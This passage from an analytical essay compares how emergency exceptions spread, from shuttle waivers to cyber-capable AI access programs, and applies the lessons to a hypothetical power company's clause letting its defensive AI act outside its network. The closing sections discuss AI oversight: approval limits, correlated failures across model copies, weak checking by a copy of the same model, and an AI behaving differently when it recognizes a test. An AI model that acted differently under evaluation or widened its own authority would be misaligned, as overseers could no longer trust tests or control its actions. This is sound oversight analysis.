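| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber | A "select group" of Daybreak Red customers |

Glasswing quadrupled in eight weeks, but the rows cover different models, so they do not form a single trend.

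Both companies announced their expansions in advance. When Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, it said it would add more organizations and offer similar abilities to many others for specific tasks. In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities from the first testers to Daybreak Blue. The expansions were therefore deliberate rather than unnoticed drift, but they could still be normalization of deviance, because NASA's managers also made formal decisions at every step.

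A better test is whether safeguards improved before access widened. In June, Anthropic wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. It planned to expand Glasswing "in the meantime". The expansion therefore relied on choosing trustworthy organizations and on the belief that attackers would soon have similar models.

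That belief was reasonable, but it will be just as reasonable next year, when attackers have even better models, so a company could use it to justify every future expansion. OpenAI made the same argument in August when it warned that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare".

OpenAI has a somewhat better record of putting safeguards in place before release. Before releasing GPT-6 Cyber, it required security keys, restricted the networks that could reach the model, and trained the model to stay on its target. In November, it was behind schedule and still working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Daybreak Blue beyond an early-access group.

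Suppose each approved organization has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious incident, through theft, malice or accident. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. With 200, it is about 18 percent. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent with 200 organizations, a program would have to cut the risk per organization to 1 in 4,000. A company might reasonably accept a higher overall risk because more defenders would find more flaws, but it should admit that it is doing so.

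A count of organizations also doesn't show changes in what each one can do. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent of OpenAI's advanced test requests and its successor completed 95.0 percent, so the exception became much wider for customers already in the program. OpenAI made the change after security researchers complained about refusals, which is feedback about usefulness, not safety. OpenAI also lets partners such as IBM and CrowdStrike use its models in products and in work for their own customers, so one approved organization may serve thousands of others.

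In late September, Google gave vetted defenders first access to its new Gemini model. Anthropic reorganized its program a week later, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber a month after that. Competition for customers could explain this timing, and so could a threat that all three companies faced.

The companies could use their records to help settle the question. They could give reviewers a mixed sample of applications from April and November, with the dates removed, and ask which met the April standard. If the reviewers rejected many more of the November applications, the standard for admission would have slipped. The companies could also run a random sample of approved users' requests through a model with the usual safeguards. If that model answered most of them, those users did not need the exception for most of their work. Publishing refusals and revocations alongside approvals would let outsiders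 see whether the vetting ever excludes anyone.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that organizations already in Glasswing move to the specialized tier without a separate procedure, and that each tier includes "new models moving forward". An organization that Anthropic approved in April for one model can therefore keep the widest access to every stronger model that follows, although nobody could have assessed those models in April. OpenAI requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, even for customers who already have its predecessor. Its user guide sets no general expiry date for approvals, but because developers now release much stronger models every few months, requiring a new decision for each one has nearly the same effect.

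## What the cases share, where they differ, and what keeps exceptions rare

OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices about how long an approval should last. Anyone designing an exception has to make choices like this. The table compares those choices and their results, ending with the power company's hypothetical clause.

| Exception | Who grants it | Trigger | When it ends | Who sees the count | Who bears the harm | Did use grow? |
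|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle waivers | The shuttle program | A part or damage that misses a requirement | No date | NASA managers | The crew | Yes, to thousands |
| Medicine-cabinet overrides at Vanderbilt | The nurse | The nurse's view of urgency | At once | Nobody outside the hospital | Patients | Yes, by two nurses' accounts |
| Coding-agent approvals | The user | A prompt | Standing approvals have no date | The developer | Users and anyone whose data the agent can reach | Yes |
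| Sailing with expired certifications | The command that needed the ship | A missed date | On a date the ship could move | Navy headquarters | The crew | Yes, from 7 to 37 percent of certifications |
| Emergency pesticide permits | Governments | A pest that nothing else controls | After 120 days in the EU, but renewable | Other EU countries and the Commission | Bees and other pollinators | Yes, by yearly renewal |
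| Submarine waivers | Engineers and a safety office outside the program | A missed requirement, with technical reasons | Often at the next repair | The Navy | The crew | Waivers stayed few, but standards slipped by the 1980s |
| Reactor emergency clause | A senior operator or a manager | Immediate danger to the public | When the need ends | The regulator | Staff and neighbors | Not as far as anyone knows |
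| Reactor enforcement discretion | The regulator | A breach where obeying would force a needless shutdown | After a short fixed period | Everyone | Staff and neighbors | No, it fell |
| Captain's emergency authority | The captain | An emergency in flight | On landing | The regulator, for airlines | Everyone aboard, including the captain | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Flying with listed faults | The airline, within the regulator's limits | A fault on the list | At a repair deadline | The regulator, for extensions | Everyone aboard | No figures |
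| OpenAI's competitor clause | OpenAI | A rival's weaker safeguards | No date | Everyone, if OpenAI announces it | The public | No known use |
| Pentagon weapons waiver | The deputy defense secretary | Urgent military need | No date | Congress's defense committees | Troops and civilians | Unknown |
| Restricted AI for cyber defenders | The developer | Defensive work by a vetted user | Usually no date | The developer, which publishes some figures | Owners of computers hit by mistake | Yes, as announced |
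| The power company's clause | The duty officer | A "severe" attack | No date | A reviewer on Monday | Strangers, such as a clinic's patients | Yes, to most weeks |

The Navy's plans and the pesticide permits both had expiry dates, yet exceptions grew in both cases. Who granted the exceptions fits the results better. Exceptions grew in the shuttle program, at Vanderbilt and in the Pacific fleet, where the people granting them also had to get the work done. They stayed rare under the nuclear regulator, which sells no electricity, and in the submarine program, whose engineers are not responsible for delivery dates. But pesticide permits grew even though governments granted them rather than farmers, and airline captains seem to have made few exceptions even though they grant them to themselves.

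How often an exception is used may depend more on how often the need arises than on any rule. Reactor emergencies are rare, so the reactor clause is weaker evidence of what keeps exceptions rare than enforcement discretion, whose use fell even though reactor parts fail regularly. The 14 cases differ in at least six ways, too many to separate these influences statistically, so any lessons have to come from how each exception worked.

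### Illustration: false emergencies

An emergency clause can become routine even if nobody lowers a standard. Suppose the power company records 10,000 security incidents a year, of which 10 are real emergencies. A detector catches 99 percent of the emergencies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other incidents.

- Real emergencies flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Other incidents flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
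- Share of flags that are real: 9.9 / 109.8, or about 9 percent

The duty officer would get about two flags a week, and ten out of eleven would be false. If the officer trusted the detector, the AI would be outside the network most weeks.

A second check would help a great deal if it were as accurate as the detector and made its mistakes independently. About 11 flags a year would pass both checks, and 91 percent of them would be real, but the company would miss one real emergency every five years instead of one every ten. If a tired person did the second check and approved 97 percent of requests, as users of coding agents did, it would remove only three of the 100 false flags.

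The problem gets worse as the company's ordinary defenses improve. If real emergencies fell from ten a year to five, the share of flags that were real would drop below 5 percent.

People may also stretch the word "emergency" when emergencies become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rarer, students began to call purple dots blue. In further experiments, people shown fewer threatening faces began to see neutral ones as threats. The effect with dots persisted even when the researchers told participants to be consistent and paid them for it.

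A duty officer in a quiet year might similarly begin to call a middling attack severe. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people called fewer dots blue, much as fewer people at NASA regarded O-ring damage as a warning as it became common. Judging dots is very different from judging cyberattacks, though. The students also had no fixed sample of blue for comparison, whereas the power company can write a numerical threshold into its clause.

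### Illustration: a sliding threshold

Use of the clause can also spread because the officer becomes more willing to act on weak evidence. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is a real emergency, *B* the harm lifting the limit would prevent in a real emergency, and *C* the harm the officer expects lifting it to do to strangers. Lifting the limit prevents *pB* of harm on average and causes *C*, so a sensible officer lifts it when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*.

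Suppose *C*/*B* starts at 0.5, so the officer wants at least an even chance that the emergency is real. If each harmless use lowers the officer's estimate of *C* by 5 percent, the threshold after *n* uses is 0.5 × 0.95^*n*.

| Harmless uses so far | Probability at which the officer lifts the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 34 | 9% |
| 50 | 4% |

The actual harm from lifting the limit is still 0.5*B*. After 20 uses, the officer will lift it for an attack with a 20 percent chance of being an emergency, even though doing so prevents only 0.2*B* of harm on average.

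A flag from the detector in the previous illustration has a 9 percent chance of being real. At first, the officer would investigate each flag before acting. After 34 harmless uses, the officer would lift the limit on the flag alone, about 110 times a year. That would prevent 9.9*B* of harm and cause 54.9*B*, so the company would be much better off without the clause. An officer who could pick out the real emergencies would prevent the same harm and cause only about 5*B*, leaving the company about 5*B* better off. The clause's value therefore depends almost entirely on how well someone separates real emergencies from false alarms.

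Some fall in perceived cost is reasonable, because a harmless use is evidence of safety. Suppose the company had expected harm in one use out of 100, based on evidence equivalent to 100 uses. After 20 more uses without harm, the estimate should fall to one in 120, a drop of about 17 percent, whereas the officer's perceived cost fell by 64 percent.

The 5 percent figure is invented, but the near-miss experiments by Dillon and Tinsley support the direction of the effect. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later study in which people took more risks when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not happen.

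### Experiments on gradual change

The slide would matter less if a reviewer noticed it. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four experiments on whether people overlook bad behavior that worsens gradually. Participants saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected other people's estimates of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

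For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other group, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates, and these are the shares they approved:

| How approvers earned money | Participants | After a gradual rise | After a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of each estimate they approved | 76 | 52% | 24% |
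| The same, in a repeat of the experiment | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| A share of each estimate they approved | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| A fixed fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| $1 for each correct judgment | 65 | 19% | 3% |

In the repeat, participants then made their own estimates. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average and the others $10.23, so the first group seemed partly to believe the inflated figures.

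These results would strongly support comparing each use of the clause with the original standard, but they are no longer reliable. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the result of one of the experiments, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page about where the paper's data came from. The page also records that Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that Bazerman never had the raw data.

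Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people's own misconduct grows gradually. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues that support the idea. In an experiment of this kind quoted by Big Think, 60 percent of participants who had earlier chances to cheat for less money cheated for $2.50 a problem, compared with about 30 percent of those who had not.

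Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). In their bidding game, some players could bribe an official with a vacation straight away, while others had to start with a banquet, which gained them a smaller advantage. According to Vice, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when players could go straight to it. For example, if 20 percent of the gradual group had engaged in severe bribery, about 55 percent of the other group would have done so.

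All these experiments concern dishonesty, and a duty officer may be honest during an attack. Together, they are poor evidence that gradual change is what deceives people. The bribery result also suggests that the officer's first use of the clause could be the most harmful, so the company should limit what a single use can do as well as watch for slow growth.

Engineering cases are better evidence that small steps can add up. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing developed MCAS, the software that repeatedly pushed down the noses of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upward. Boeing later expanded the software's authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. The power company's AI could gain authority in the same way.

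### Rewriting the duty officer's clause

The cases suggest six changes to the clause. To estimate how much delay each would add, suppose an attack has reached 50 machines and that number doubles every ten minutes.

| Feature | New wording | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | The attack has reached 400 machines or is about to endanger people, and nothing inside the network would stop it | Up to 30 minutes, if the officer has to wait for 400 |
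| Separate authority | Someone outside the security team must agree before the AI disables a server | About five minutes, and ten at most |
| Expiry | Permission covers one named server for one hour; the clause lapses after a year or when the AI model changes | A few minutes per renewal |
| Public count | The company publishes uses, refusals and total incidents every quarter | None during an attack |
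| Review of each use | An outsider examines the server and the account within a week | None during an attack; about four hours of work afterwards |
| Separate channel | Suppliers and hosting firms agree in advance on what the AI may do and when | Weeks beforehand, but less delay in an attack |

These times are guesses. The company could get better ones by running drills at three in the morning.

A numerical trigger such as 400 machines is easy to check, but malicious software on 60 control-room machines could be worse than on 400 office laptops, so the new wording includes danger to people. An officer could most easily interpret that part too broadly, so reviewers should start with the uses that relied on it.

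The power company has less time to consult a separate authority than the submarine program does, but more than an airline captain has in an emergency. In five minutes, 50 infected machines would become about 71, which is usually an acceptable increase while waiting for a second opinion on shutting down someone else's server. In the meantime, the AI could block the server's traffic at the company's own network boundary, which requires no exception.

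The second person should not be responsible for how long outages last. For example, two utilities could have their on-call staff approve each other's requests. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the officer could act alone, and the log would mark the use as unapproved. A rise in unapproved uses would mean the company had stopped staffing the phone.

When an exception expires, someone should have to fix the cause, as with an airline's repair deadlines. If attackers get in three times through the same weakness, such as an old connection to a supplier, the officer should lose the power to lift the limit for that weakness until the company closes it or the board grants an extension. If a fourth attack came before either happened, the board would have to meet in a hurry, which could cause a harmful delay in a real emergency.

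The public count should appear with the numbers of refusals and total incidents, so that readers can see whether officers are using the clause in a larger share of attacks. Publishing quarterly keeps attackers from learning about a defense while it is in use.

Publicizing exceptions helps keep them rare only if the audience disapproves of them. Before the cruise ship Costa Concordia hit rocks off the Italian island of Giglio in 2012, killing 32 people, cruise ships had often sailed close to the shore to salute the inhabitants. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, the mayor had written to thank a captain for the "unequalled spectacle". Customers who like short outages might also welcome a rising count of exceptions.

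Reviewing every use is practical only while uses are rare. At four hours per review, 110 uses a year would take 440 hours, roughly a quarter of one person's working time, while 11 would take 44 hours. The form should include a question about what would have happened if the server had belonged to a hospital, so that the reviewer does not record a lucky escape as a success. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organizations answer safety objections in writing and escalate them outside the chain of command that is under pressure to deliver.

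A separate channel for recurring needs might do the most to keep use of the clause rare, as it seems to have done for nuclear plants and airlines. If most attacks come through two suppliers, the power company can get their permission to disconnect infected machines. Hosting firms could promise to answer the company's reports within 15 minutes. These agreements also need expiry dates, or routine exceptions will build up in them instead.

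The added protections could also make the officer bolder. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites several papers warning that people may treat a new safeguard as a solution and then skip older precautions. An officer who knows a second person must agree might investigate less carefully before calling.

### How good is the theory?

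All this advice is based on the assumption that growing use of exceptions is dangerous. Much of the evidence comes from disasters, and investigators rarely study organizations that bend their rules without having an accident. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, argues that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If nine in ten organizations regularly broke their own rules, and this had no effect on safety, investigators would still find broken rules before nine in ten accidents.

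*Rasmussen and practical drift* answers that drift includes changes in how people perceive risk and set priorities, as well as broken rules. That is true, but someone who already knows about the accident can find those changes as easily as they can find broken rules.

A stronger reply is that several of the cases do not depend on a disaster. Analysts recorded the repeated pesticide permits and the standing permissions for coding agents as they accumulated. Auditors found complacency in the submarine program while its loss record still looked excellent. These cases are good evidence that exceptions spread but much weaker evidence that the spread causes disasters.

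Research on the shuttle offers a partial check because it covers missions that ended safely. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study that found far more reported anomalies on early shuttle missions than on the later ones that preceded the two losses. The researchers thought people had stopped reporting familiar problems, although some of the decline could have come from engineers fixing them.

The wider literature offers less evidence than its size suggests. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on high-risk industries, selected from 147 search results. Most of the 33 were conceptual, and 21 relied on secondary data. A single researcher coded them all, and the review's model of how deviance becomes normal is untested. Sedlar and colleagues could not recommend specific interventions, so their review provides no direct support for the six features in the clause.

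Barkett and colleagues cite this review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector it examined. However, the reviewers searched for papers that used "normalization of deviance" or similar terms, and dropped papers that did not discuss the idea. Papers chosen this way would probably find normalization of deviance in every sector even if it were uncommon. The review cannot show how often the process happens, but it can show what researchers think drives it, such as production pressure, which 11 of the 14 healthcare papers discussed.

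Many departures are also improvements. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, calls the normal pattern a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle situations the rules do not cover. According to a paper in the review on the process industry, shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help an organization meet its targets. If the power company's officers discover that disabling a certain kind of server is always safe, forbidding it would waste their knowledge.

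The company can keep such an improvement by testing it and revising the rule. Sedlar and colleagues report that when people leave workarounds undocumented, even helpful ones, nobody challenges the workarounds and the norm shifts. A written revision gives people a chance to object, but it takes time, so officers would sometimes have to follow a rule they had good reason to think was wrong.

Refusing a justified exception can also do serious harm. The review points out that in medicine and firefighting, people can die when someone fails to take the right action, not only when someone takes the wrong one. Firefighters have complained that wearing protective equipment correctly slows rescues. In the threshold illustration, refusing to act when an attack has a 90 percent chance of being an emergency would prevent 0.5*B* of harm to strangers but give up 0.9*B* of protection.

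If an officer refuses to act and the attack causes a blackout, people will probably blame the attacker rather than the refusal, so the company should review refusals as well as uses of the exception. A reviewer who finds that officers often refused when they should have acted would have good reason to loosen the trigger.

### What is different about AI

The cases differ most obviously in speed. The officer's threshold fell to the level of a bare flag after 34 harmless uses. Human officers might take months to reach that number, but an AI that judged emergencies itself could reach it in minutes. If the AI also learned from its own record of success, the standard could be gone before the reviewer arrived on Monday. A one-hour limit would not prevent this, so permission for an AI should also end after a small number of actions.

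Waiting for human approval also does more damage when an attack spreads faster. If an attack doubled every ten seconds instead of every ten minutes, it would grow from 50 machines to 400 in half a minute, and a five-minute phone call would be useless. The company would have to decide in advance what the AI could do alone. It could allow actions that are easy to undo and require a person's approval for the rest, accepting that approval would sometimes come too late.

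A less familiar problem is that identical copies of an AI can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 200 utilities face the same misleading signal one night, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly declaring an emergency. If 200 duty officers judged independently, about two would get it wrong. If the utilities instead used copies of one AI that all reacted identically, the average would still be two, but there would be a 1 percent chance that all 200 would get it wrong. One utility's AI might then disable a server at another, whose AI would treat this as an attack and lift its own limit.

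Each utility's expiry date and review would do little about this, because they would cover only that utility's use. The developer, or a body that all the utilities report to, would need to track the total number of uses and be able to stop every copy. A second AI that checks the first also adds little if it is a copy of the same model, because the arithmetic for the second check holds only if the two make mistakes independently.

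Copies also have advantages. A company can put a copy of its AI through 10,000 simulated attacks, which it could not do with its duty officer, and a correction to the model can reach every utility. This partly makes up for the lack of history, as long as the simulated attacks resemble real ones and the AI does not behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Aviation has learned much of what it knows from accidents and near misses. Georgetown McDonough School of Business describes an analysis of airlines by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who warn that successful organizations tend to become complacent because they settle into routines and search less for improvements. Defensive AI has few accidents to study, so its near misses matter more. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like aviation's, in which people can report problems anonymously and without blame.

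AI failures can also be harder to recognize. Barkett and colleagues point out that an engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether an AI is behaving normally. A clinic whose booking system went down for an hour might assume an ordinary fault and never learn that a power company's AI was responsible. The clause should therefore require the company to tell the owner of every outside computer the AI touches, because the owner may be the only person who knows what the interruption did.
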